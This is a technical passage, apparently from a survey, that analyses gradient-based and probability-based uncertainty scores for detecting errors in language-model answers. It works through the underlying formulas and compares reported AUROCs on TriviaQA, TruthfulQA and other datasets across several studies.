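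The opposite failure also occurs. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase of it wrong. SemGrad might flag the original answer because it is unstable. A user might welcome the warning, but it would lower SemGrad's AUROC because the answer was right.

SemGrad has its largest lead over other scores on TruthfulQA, even though stable errors should cause it the most trouble there. Those other scores mostly have the same weakness, so SemGrad can beat them without overcoming it. Its average AUROC on TruthfulQA is about 0.70, which means it still ranks roughly three in ten pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

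## Whether a gradient says more than the probabilities do

The backward pass for any gradient-based score begins at the logits, where the gradient depends only on the model's output probabilities. A gradient can therefore add information about errors only through the later steps, when the chain rule carries it back to the weights or hidden states.

### The gradient at the logits

The softmax formula gives the log-probability of an answer token $y$ as $\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A small increase in the token's own logit raises the first term by the same amount and the second by $p_y$ times that amount. An increase in any other logit $z_i$ affects only the second term, so it lowers $\log p_y$ at the rate $p_i$. The gradient is therefore

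$$\nabla_z \log p_y = e_y - p$$

Here $p$ is the list of all the token probabilities, and the one-hot vector $e_y$ has a 1 in the place of token $y$ and 0 everywhere else. If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient for the most probable one is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). The squared length is

$$\lVert e_y - p\rVert^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$$

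This is 0.17 for the most probable token. It would be 1.03 or 1.33 if the model had written one of the other two.

The probability of the answer token, $p_y$, largely determines the gradient's length. The squared length is close to $(1-p_y)^2$ if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, and it is $2(1-p_y)^2$ if one alternative has all of it. The length can therefore rank two tokens differently from the negative log-likelihood only if their values of $1-p_y$ are within a factor of about 1.4 of each other.

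Averaging the squared length over all the tokens the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, gives $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. The sum $\sum_i p_i^2$ is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. Its negative logarithm is the Rényi-2 entropy, also called collision entropy:

$$H_2 = -\log \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\lVert \nabla_z \log p_y\rVert^2\big] = 1 - e^{-H_2}$$

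For the three-token vocabulary, $H_2$ is 0.66 and the average squared length of the gradient at the logits is 0.49. This average is therefore another form of entropy score.

Averaging the gradient's squared length over possible tokens, rather than using only the token the model wrote, can reverse which of two positions appears more certain. Suppose the written token has probability 0.5, and the remaining probability either belongs to one alternative or is split equally among fifty. With fifty alternatives, the token entropy is higher, and the average squared length rises from 0.50 to 0.745. But the squared length for the written token falls from 0.50 to 0.255, so a score based on that token alone would rank the position with fifty alternatives as more certain.

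*DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to explain a problem in training image-and-text models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. If a model writes a false token with high confidence, the gradient at the logits is close to zero, so the penalty hardly changes the model. The method compensates by giving more weight to corrections of confident tokens, up to a cap. An error detector that uses the same gradient has the same problem, because the errors that probabilities miss also produce almost no gradient at the logits.

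### Differentiating the probability or its logarithm

Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability of the answer, while SemGrad and ParaGrad differentiate its logarithm. The chain rule gives $\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y$, so the squared length for the probability has an extra factor of $p_y^2$. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the two versions are:

| Probability of the written token | Log-probability: $2(1-p)^2$ | Probability: $2p^2(1-p)^2$ |
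|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.016 |

As a token becomes less likely, the gradient of its log-probability keeps growing, but the gradient of its probability is largest at 0.5 and then shrinks. This shrinkage makes sense when estimating how much a probability varies between versions of a model, since a probability near zero has little room to vary. It is a drawback in an error detector, because a very low probability is usually a warning sign.

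With only two tokens, the choice between the gradient of the log-probability and the gradient of the probability would not matter under greedy decoding, which always picks the token with a probability of at least 0.5. In that range both gradients shrink as the probability rises, so they rank answers the same way. A real vocabulary is much larger, and its most likely token may have a probability far below 0.5. If ten tokens each have probability 0.1, the squared length of the gradient is 0.9 for the log-probability and 0.009 for the probability. The second figure is lower than the 0.016 for a token with probability 0.9, so by that measure the model would count as more certain when ten tokens are equally likely than when it strongly favors one.

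This is most likely to happen at the start of a name the model does not know, when dozens of first tokens may be plausible. Averaging over the answer's tokens does not remove the problem, because the gradient of the mean probability weights each token's log-probability gradient by the token's probability, which shrinks the gradients of the least probable tokens most. If a small model often guesses at unfamiliar names on TriviaQA, many of its errors could end up among the answers that look most certain. This may be partly why the isotropic score did little better than chance there, and it would not affect scores based on the log-probability.

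With two tokens, the squared length $2p^2(1-p)^2$ is twice the square of $p(1-p)$, the companion score that Grünefeld and colleagues use for aleatoric uncertainty. Their epistemic and aleatoric scores therefore rank two-way choices identically at the logits, so any real separation between the two kinds of uncertainty has to come from the layers below.

### The gradient of the output layer

The output matrix $W$ multiplies the final hidden state $h$ to produce the logits. The derivative with respect to the weight that connects entry $j$ of the hidden state to token $i$ is the logit gradient for token $i$ multiplied by $h_j$. For one answer token, the whole gradient is the table of these products, and its length is a product too:

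$$\lVert \nabla_W \log p_y \rVert = \lVert e_y - p \rVert \cdot \lVert h \rVert$$

If the hidden state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient for the most probable token has length $0.42 \times 5 = 2.1$. The factor 0.42 is computed from the probabilities, so the only new information is the length of the hidden state.

The formula is even simpler if we sum absolute values instead of squares. The absolute values in $e_y - p$ sum to $2(1-p_y)$, since the entry for $y$ is $1-p_y$ and the absolute values of the others also sum to $1-p_y$. The sum for the whole matrix is $2(1-p_y)\lVert h\rVert_1$, where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state.

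ParaGrad averages absolute values over this matrix after weighting each token by its entropy. On a one-token answer it is therefore proportional to

$$\omega\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where $\omega$ is the token entropy. A program can compute this from a forward pass, as long as the model does not reuse the output matrix to encode its input tokens, as some models do. For longer answers the program must add the tokens' tables together before taking absolute values, but it still needs only the probabilities and the final hidden states.

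Any success ParaGrad has on short answers may come more from combining entropy, probability and the final hidden state than from information in the rest of the network. If a version of ExGrad uses the same matrix and omits the entropy weight, its ranking of one-token answers can differ from G-NLL's only because of the size of the hidden state.

### When a large gradient means familiarity

ParaGrad and SemGrad treat a large gradient as a sign that the model may be wrong. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, treat a large gradient as a sign that an image resembles the training data. Their score, GradNorm, adds up the absolute values of the output layer's gradient. The loss they differentiate has a uniform distribution as its target, with a probability of $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes, instead of the predicted class.

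The gradient at the logits then measures how far the prediction is from uniform. It is zero if the model has no preference between classes and large if it strongly favors one. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine:

| Probability of the top class | Sum of absolute values, uniform target | Sum of absolute values, predicted class as target |
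|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

As the sum for one target rises, the sum for the other falls, and in this example the two always add up to 1.8. Classifiers tend to be more confident about familiar images, so a familiar image has a large gradient with the uniform target and a small one with the predicted class as the target. Huang and colleagues confirmed this reversal in their experiments.

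The choice of target doesn't explain every disagreement. According to Igoe and colleagues, Lee and AlRegib also used a uniform target in earlier work but expected unfamiliar images to have larger gradients. They reasoned that a network would need bigger changes to learn an image for which it lacked useful features. The formula doesn't support that expectation for the output layer. If the hidden state stays the same size, the uniform target gives a larger gradient there whenever the model is more confident.

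*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) trained a small network on the gradients that a language model produces when it predicts German definite articles. The model often gave the correct article a probability so close to 1 that the gradient was almost zero, which made the small network's training unstable. Switching the target to a different article, to which the model gave a much lower probability, produced more informative gradients.

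### Gradients compared with their components

Huang and colleagues showed that GradNorm is the product of a hidden-state part, $\lVert h\rVert_1$, and a probability part, the total difference between the prediction and a uniform distribution. Igoe and colleagues derived a similar result for the output-layer version of their own score, ExGrad:

$$\text{ExGrad} = 2\,\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k) = 2\,\lVert h\rVert_1\big(1 - e^{-H_2}\big)$$

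They then tested whether the components could work without the gradient. In one set of tests the familiar and unfamiliar images came from different members of a group of three small collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, and photographs of objects and animals. In the other, the familiar images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the unfamiliar ones from four further collections. The AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks an unfamiliar image as less familiar than a familiar one:

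| Score | Small collections | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| GradNorm's probability part alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| ExGrad's probability part alone | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy multiplied by $\lVert h\rVert_1$ | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it depends on their overall level as well as on the probabilities. Computing it does not require a backward pass.

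On the small collections, the probability parts alone did at least as well as the full gradient scores. The gaps are small compared with the variation between pairs of collections, so the result shows only that the gradients were unnecessary. On ImageNet, the size of the hidden state helped GradNorm and energy, but the best score in the table is that size multiplied by energy, which uses no gradient. Igoe and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.917 by measuring the hidden state's size differently, but they chose that measure using the test images.

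ExGrad's AUROC on ImageNet is probably low because it multiplies two quantities that partly cancel. Familiar images tend to have larger hidden states, as Huang and colleagues found, but smaller values of ExGrad's probability part. The same cancellation could explain why GradNorm did so badly when Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as its target. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, that version also accepted about 95% of the unfamiliar images from a collection of scenes, as random scores would. With the uniform target, GradNorm accepted 46% of them.

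This conflict should be smaller in language models. Liang and colleagues point out that current transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, normalize the hidden state before the output matrix. This discards the hidden state's original length. Learned multipliers then scale some entries more than others, so the final length still varies, but probably less than in the image classifiers. If so, the output-layer gradient of a one-token answer contains even less information beyond the probabilities.

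Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients detect missing features. Their score combined the test image with one training image from each class, so that a change in the weights had to suit familiar images as well as the new one. If the gradient measured how much the network still had to learn about an image, using every layer should have improved detection, but the AUROC was 0.787 with gradients from all layers and 0.925 with the last layer alone. Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction for GradNorm on ImageNet, with 0.811 for all layers and 0.863 for the last.

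These experiments are good evidence that a gradient score can work well for reasons other than the gradient. But they concern unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, and an image classifier produces one label instead of a sequence of tokens, so they do not rule out useful information in the lower layers of a language model.

### What the lower layers could add

A step below the output layer, the gradient already contains something that the probabilities lack. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, use the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the final hidden state:

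$$\nabla_h \log p_y = w_y - \sum_i p_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is token $i$'s vector in the output matrix. The gradient is the written token's vector minus the average vector of all the tokens the model might have written.

Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5 and the written one has the vector (1, 0). If the alternative's vector is (0.9, 0.1), the gradient with respect to the hidden state has length 0.07. If the alternative's vector is (−1, 0), the length is 1. The probabilities, and therefore the gradient at the logits, are the same in both cases. If tokens with related meanings have similar vectors, the gradient with respect to the hidden state would be smaller when the choice is between near-synonyms, much as semantic entropy is lower when whole answers share a meaning. This score does not need a backward pass either. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* computes it from the forward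 pass with almost no extra computation.

To reach lower layers, the backward pass multiplies this vector by further matrices, which depend on the question and the answer so far and determine how strongly each layer can influence the output. Two answers with identical probabilities can therefore have very different gradients in these layers, and the case for parameter gradients relies on this. For answers of several tokens, there are also the cross-terms, which depend on whether the tokens' probabilities are sensitive to the same weights.

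However, the matrices multiply a vector that shrinks in proportion to $1-p_y$ when there is only one alternative. At a probability of 0.999, this factor is a hundredth of its value at 0.9. A false answer at 0.999 would therefore have as long a gradient as one at 0.9 only if the lower layers were a hundred times as sensitive. The same limit applies to both parameter gradients and semantic gradients when the target is the model's own answer.

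One could isolate the contribution of the lower layers by dividing the gradient's length by $\lVert e_y - p\rVert$, which removes the factor that comes from the probabilities at the logits. If the ratio still ranked wrong answers above right ones, the network's sensitivity would itself be informative. One could also use the gradient's direction instead of its length.

### Grad Detect

Grad Detect, the method of Kamat and colleagues, uses only direction and does not take the model's answer as its target. It works as follows:

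1. The model answers a set of questions by greedy decoding. Another language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not an answer.
2. For each question, a program attaches a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", in place of the model's answer. It computes the gradient of the loss on that reply for one weight matrix in every layer, the matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward block.
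3. For half of the questions, the program averages the gradients of each category, layer by layer. These averages are the reference gradients.
4. For every other question, it measures the cosine similarity between the question's gradient and the reference gradients. A model with 32 layers and three categories gives a table of 96 numbers.
5. A small transformer learns from marked examples to predict the category from this table.

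The fixed reply avoids vanishing gradients. A model that is certain of its answer may still give "Sure" a moderate or low probability as the opening word, so the gradient need not be close to zero. Kamat and colleagues chose cosine similarity because, they argue, the gradient's magnitude varies with the text's length and with the vocabulary.

The eleven models they tested came from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.78 and 0.86 for every model on every dataset:

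| Dataset | AUROC across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81–0.86 |
| SciQ | 0.78–0.84 |
| PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things) | 0.80–0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.80–0.86 |

Within each family, the AUROC rose or stayed level as the models got larger. The similarity between datasets is surprising because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, half of which are used to compute the reference gradients, so the classifier has few examples to learn from. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

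Because the reply is fixed, Grad Detect scores the question and not a particular answer. If a model answered the Eagles question once with 2017 and once with 1960, both answers would get the same score. In these tests each model gives one answer per question, so a classifier could do well by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong, perhaps those about obscure names. That is useful, but it differs from detecting an error in the model's answer. All twelve combinations of reply and reference had accuracies within 2 percentage points of one another, which also suggests that the useful information comes from the question.

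The strongest alternative explanation is that the classifier uses information about the model's activations contained in the gradient. For a single token position, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the activations entering the matrix and the signal from the backward pass. The cosine similarity of two such gradients is therefore the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their backward signals. If the backward signals were identical, Grad Detect would be comparing only activations.

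The classifier that Kamat and colleagues trained on hidden states does not rule this out. In their results, it did worse than the highest token probability on all eleven models, which contradicts their statement that it beat all the methods based on the model's output. It was therefore a weak baseline, and it used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them. A fairer test would compare the activations in every layer with average activations for each category, using the same procedure as for the gradients.

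The tests on subsets of layers leave this issue open. Kamat and colleagues emphasize that the last five layers alone kept nearly all of the accuracy, but the first five also did well. With the smallest Qwen model on TriviaQA, accuracy was 75.0% with all layers, 74.2% with the last five and 72.8% with the first five. Guessing would give 50%, because they balanced the categories. The layers seem to contain largely the same information, as one would expect if that information described the question.

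### More information and better scores

Liang and colleagues offer a general argument for looking inside the model. They distinguish four readouts, or points in the computation that a score can be calculated from: the updates that each component of a layer adds to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each readout after the first is a function of the one before it. Adding up the updates gives the hidden state, the output matrix and softmax turn the hidden state into token probabilities, and grouping answers by meaning turns probabilities over wordings into probabilities over meanings.

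A later readout therefore cannot contain more information than an earlier one, and each step loses some. For example, normalization turns a hidden state and twice that state into the same probabilities, so no score computed from the probabilities can distinguish them. This loss matters if correctness is related to the size of the hidden state. Other losses do no harm, such as discarding an answer's wording when only its meaning matters.

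The argument shows that earlier readouts could support a score at least as good as any later one, but it does not provide such a score. The text of the question comes even earlier and, for a fixed model, determines the hidden states, the probabilities of every answer and the gradients of those probabilities, but nobody can rank errors by applying a simple formula to its letters. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish the available information from the information a given method can use.

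They measured usable information by training classifiers to predict correctness for three models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They started with features from the meanings of twenty sampled answers and the greedy one, then added features from the earlier readouts one at a time. The ranges below cover the three models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam:

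| Features available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871–0.884 | 0.893–0.922 | 0.768–0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884–0.894 | 0.899–0.929 | 0.773–0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.897–0.908 | 0.907–0.965 | 0.774–0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.900–0.910 | 0.913–0.960 | 0.775–0.807 |

Adding features from further inside the model mostly brings small gains. The largest was for the instruction-tuned Qwen on PopQA, where hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.965. Adding the component updates then lowered it to 0.960, even though the classifier kept all the earlier features. Extra features can make a classifier worse if they mostly add noise. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which supports the view that a model's internal state can reveal mistakes that its probabilities don't.

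Simple scores used less of this information than the classifiers did. Liang and colleagues compared one established score for each readout with the corresponding classifier, and none of the scores did better. Semantic entropy captured most of the information that the classifier could extract from the answers' meanings. INSIDE, a score that uses the hidden states of several sampled answers, fell to chance on MMLU because the samples had nearly identical hidden states. A classifier with access to hidden states still had an AUROC of about 0.8 on MMLU.

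The length of a gradient can fail in a similar way. Suppose $1-p$ is 0.5 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a right one, so the probabilities rank them correctly, but the lower layers multiply these values by a sensitivity that varies from 1 to 10 for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as the length of the question. If the sensitivity is 1 for the wrong answer and 10 for the right one, their gradients have lengths 0.5 and 1, and the ranking is reversed. The gradient reflects both the probability and the sensitivity, and its length combines them into one number, mixing useful information with noise. A trained classifier might learn to separate them.

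Training on marked answers may account for much of Grad Detect's advantage over scores that don't use it. On TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Grad Detect had an AUROC of 0.86. With the same model and dataset, Liang and colleagues' classifier reached 0.871 using only the meanings of sampled answers, and 0.884 when it also used token probabilities. The comparison is rough because the two papers chose and marked questions differently. Still, it suggests that a classifier trained on the model's outputs can match one trained on its gradients, although Liang and colleagues' classifier needs twenty sampled answers per question and Grad Detect needs none.

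## Which scores find errors when a question has one right answer, and when it has several

Two 2026 studies compared gradient-based and information-based scores on TriviaQA, where all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and on TruthfulQA, where they often differ in meaning. In both studies, the best score depended on the dataset. But on TriviaQA, parameter gradients were almost useless in one study and among the best scores in the other.

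### Results for the isotropic score

Grünefeld and colleagues tested OLMo 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B and Phi-4, all in compressed versions that store the weights at reduced precision. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
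| $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| $p(1-p)$ and gradient combined | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

P(True), a score obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is true, was clearly the best on TriviaQA but not much better than guessing on TruthfulQA, where the combined score was best.

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the four models and 300 bootstrap runs, each of which redraws the answers at random, so they mix differences between models with sampling error. On TriviaQA, where each model supplied thousands of answers, sampling error should be only about 0.01 or 0.02, so nearly all of the 0.07 for the gradient must come from differences between models.

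The combined score comes from a logistic regression with two inputs, fitted to marked answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b_0 + b_1\,p(1-p) + b_2\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

The two scores cannot simply be added, because the isotropic method leaves the gradient's scale unknown. Every other score in the table has a regression with only one input.

Adding the gradient to $p(1-p)$ raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, and the interval included zero. The TruthfulQA interval is probably too narrow, because it treats ten random train-test splits of the same answers as separate observations. On its own, the gradient did not differ significantly from semantic entropy or P(True) on TruthfulQA. Most of the combined score's success therefore comes from $p(1-p)$.

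Only the gradient was combined with another score. P(True) might also have improved in combination with another score, because it and the gradient ranked answers quite differently, with a correlation of about −0.2 on both datasets.

### Results for SemGrad and ParaGrad

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings* tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Each model gave greedy answers to 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. These are averages over the three models for nine of the fourteen scores:

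| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridGrad | 0.839 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| SemGrad | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.703 |
| ParaGrad | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.670 |
| SAR | 0.841 | 0.749 | 0.670 |
| ExGrad | 0.834 | 0.743 | 0.641 |
| G-NLL | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.605 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.829 | 0.721 | 0.648 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.800 | 0.652 | 0.631 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.645 | 0.524 |

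When questions had one right answer, gradients and probabilities detected errors about equally well. The gradient-based score ParaGrad beat G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, by 0.010 on TriviaQA and tied with it on SciQ. A gain of that size may not justify the extra computation of a backward pass.

The gaps are wider on TruthfulQA. SemGrad's AUROC was 0.097 higher than G-NLL's and 0.033 higher than that of SAR, the best information-based score. The paper reports no error bars, but a standard formula gives a sampling error of about 0.02 for one model's AUROC on 817 questions. The lead over G-NLL is too large to dismiss as chance, but the lead over SAR is less certain.

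The paper's text overstates SemGrad's average lead over ExGrad on TruthfulQA, stating 6.82 percentage points where the AUROCs in its table give 6.19. The leads it states over SAR and ParaGrad match the table to within rounding, and the error does not change the order of the methods.

The paper also reports the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers left after the most uncertain ones are withheld, averaged over every possible share withheld. On TruthfulQA it was 46% for SemGrad, 48% for SAR and 52% for G-NLL, so even with SemGrad, almost half of the remaining answers were wrong on average.

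### The conflict over TriviaQA

The gap between the studies is not confined to gradients. They had three other kinds of score in common, and all three did better on TriviaQA in the SemGrad paper:

| Score | TriviaQA, Grünefeld and colleagues | TriviaQA, SemGrad paper | TruthfulQA, Grünefeld and colleagues | TruthfulQA, SemGrad paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter gradient | 0.52 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64–0.67 |
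| Length-normalised entropy | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Length-normalised entropy gives the most informative comparison, because both studies sampled ten answers and normalised the log-probabilities by length, without using a gradient. Its AUROC still differs by 0.31 between the studies, about as much as the parameter gradient's does. Differences in the models, the answers or the marking must therefore have lowered the AUROC of several scores in one study or raised it in the other.

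This weakens the conclusion that Grünefeld and colleagues draw from TriviaQA. Because the gradient was near chance there, they suggest that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than researchers had assumed. But two established entropy scores were also near chance, and both have done much better on TriviaQA in other work. *Semantic Uncertainty*, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy. Since these scores failed too, the gradient's poor result is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty in particular.

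The papers also describe TriviaQA in opposite ways. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that on TriviaQA, memorised distortions make uncertainty largely independent of correctness. The SemGrad paper uses the token entropies of answers from Llama 3.1 8B to argue that TriviaQA produced far fewer confident wrong answers than SciQ. It gives this as the reason scores based on confidence worked well. The two descriptions cannot both be true of TriviaQA in general, though each may hold for the models that study tested.

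Much of the conflict disappears when each score is compared only with others from the same study. In both studies, parameter gradients contributed little beyond the probabilities on TriviaQA and more on TruthfulQA. In one study, adding the gradient to $p(1-p)$ gained 0.006 on TriviaQA and 0.027 on TruthfulQA. In the other, replacing G-NLL with ParaGrad gained 0.010 and 0.064, though these gains also include the effect of ParaGrad's entropy weights.

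### Differences between the gradient scores

The two parameter gradients are different quantities, which could explain part of the gap for gradients but none of the gap for entropies:

| Choice | Isotropic score | ParaGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity differentiated | Probability | Log-probability |
| Combination over tokens | Mean | Sum weighted by token entropy |
| Weights | All, according to the derivation | Output matrix only |
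| Reduction to one number | Squared length | Average absolute value |

Differentiating the probability shrinks the gradient for very unlikely tokens, which can make some guesses look certain. ExGrad reached 0.834 on TriviaQA without ParaGrad's entropy weights, so those weights cannot explain most of the difference.

Taking the mean instead of the sum can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a right answer has three tokens, a wrong answer has six, and within each answer the token gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. The gradient of the sum has length 1.73 for the right answer and 2.45 for the wrong one. The squared length of the mean gradient is 0.33 for the right answer and 0.17 for the wrong one. So if wrong answers tend to be longer, summing helps to detect them, while averaging makes them look more certain.

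Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones in at least some settings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, with a language model as judge. The number of tokens in a single answer, used as an uncertainty score, had an AUROC of 0.640 for Llama and 0.729 for Mistral. The average length of ten sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.716 and 0.750. The study counted refusals as errors, which may explain part of the effect, since a refusal is usually longer than a name.

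Answer length probably does not explain the high AUROCs in the SemGrad paper. On TriviaQA, its length-normalised entropy scored 0.829, only 0.009 below G-NLL, which sums over tokens. If the high scores had depended mainly on answer length, normalising for it should have lowered the AUROC much more.

Grünefeld and colleagues derive their score for all of a model's weights but do not say which weights they computed gradients for in practice. Software for 4-bit models usually holds the compressed weights fixed and computes no gradients for them. Unless they worked around this, their score may have covered only the uncompressed parts of the model. Their results would then be a weaker test of the theory, which is about uncertainty in every weight.

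The regression step could also have worsened the gradient score's results. In a regression with one input, the direction of the slope depends on whether right or wrong answers have the higher average score, so a few extreme values can reverse it. Suppose four right answers have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10, and four wrong answers have scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3. The wrong answer has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so using the score directly to detect errors gives an AUROC of 0.75. But the right answers have the higher average, 3.25 against 2.5. The regression therefore predicts that answers with higher scores are more likely to be right, and the AUROC falls to 0.25.

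Something like this may have happened with Phi-4 on TriviaQA, where the gradient's AUROC was 0.42. With thousands of answers, a fitted score is unlikely to fall that far below 0.5 by chance. But reversing the direction would raise that AUROC to 0.58 and the average over the four models only from 0.52 to 0.56, so the regression cannot explain most of the conflict.

### Prompts and answer length

The way a prompt asks for an answer affects entropy scores as well as gradients. *The Illusion of Progress* measured the effect on entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the SemGrad paper. With the same judge, the AUROC of length-normalised entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.636 with no worked examples in the prompt to 0.829 with five that showed the expected answer format.

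Prompting could therefore explain more than half of the 0.31 gap in length-normalised entropy. It is a less convincing explanation for semantic entropy, which rose only from 0.832 to 0.849 for Llama and from 0.707 to 0.765 for Mistral. All four figures are far above the 0.55 that Grünefeld and colleagues measured.

Longer answers might explain that result. Aichberger and colleagues found AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.63 for semantic entropy when models answered in sentences. Grünefeld and colleagues do not give their question-answering prompt, but their running times suggest that their models' answers were several times longer than those in the SemGrad paper. On TruthfulQA, their models took between 4.5 and 10.7 seconds to generate ten answers, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 seconds per answer. In the SemGrad paper, Llama 3.1 8B took 0.15 seconds to answer a TruthfulQA question on an older processor.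 Even OLMo, with an eighth as many weights, took about three times as long per answer in Grünefeld and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because compression can slow a model down.

When a score is averaged over a whole answer, extra words weaken the signal from the one word that matters. Suppose a model answers the El Alamein question with a single token. The score $p(1-p)$ is 0.05 if the model gives the right country with a probability of 0.95, and 0.25 if it gives a wrong country with a probability of 0.5. If the country is instead one of ten tokens in a sentence, and the other nine each have a probability of 0.98, the average score is 0.022 for the right answer and 0.043 for the wrong one. The wrong answer's score therefore falls from about five times the right answer's to about twice.

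Wording can then give the right answer a more uncertain score than the wrong one. If two of the other tokens in the right answer have probabilities of 0.5, perhaps because the model could have written "happened" instead of "took place", the right answer's average rises to 0.068. Mean gradients have the same problem, because every token contributes to the average whether or not it affects the meaning.

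The selection of answers may matter too. The correlation analysis by Grünefeld and colleagues used 811 TruthfulQA answers from Llama 2 but only 455 from Phi-4, and 7,885 TriviaQA answers from Llama 2 but 3,270 from Phi-4. If their AUROCs come from the same answers, the four models were scored on different sets of questions, and any rule that removed answers could have removed unusually easy or hard ones.

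### How the judge can distort AUROC

Papers on uncertainty mark answers by different criteria, often without stating them clearly, and then compare the results, as Liang and colleagues point out. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what marking errors do to AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they push the measured value toward 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

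$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.84 becomes 0.77. The order of the scores does not change, because $a+b-1$ is the same for all of them.

The formula shows that the judge's random marking errors alone cannot explain the gradient score's low AUROC on TriviaQA. In the study by Grünefeld and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.69. Even if P(True) were a perfect detector, $a+b-1$ would have to be at least 0.38 to produce that figure. A gradient score with a true AUROC of 0.84 would then have had a measured AUROC of at least 0.63, well above the reported 0.52.

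Marking errors do more damage when they depend on the same feature as the score being tested, because they can then change the ranking of methods. Answer length is the clearest example of such a feature. Many studies have marked answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Egypt" and the model writes "The Battle of El Alamein took place in Egypt". Only one of the nine words matches, so the ROUGE score is 0.2. A study that uses a common threshold of 0.3 would mark this correct answer wrong.

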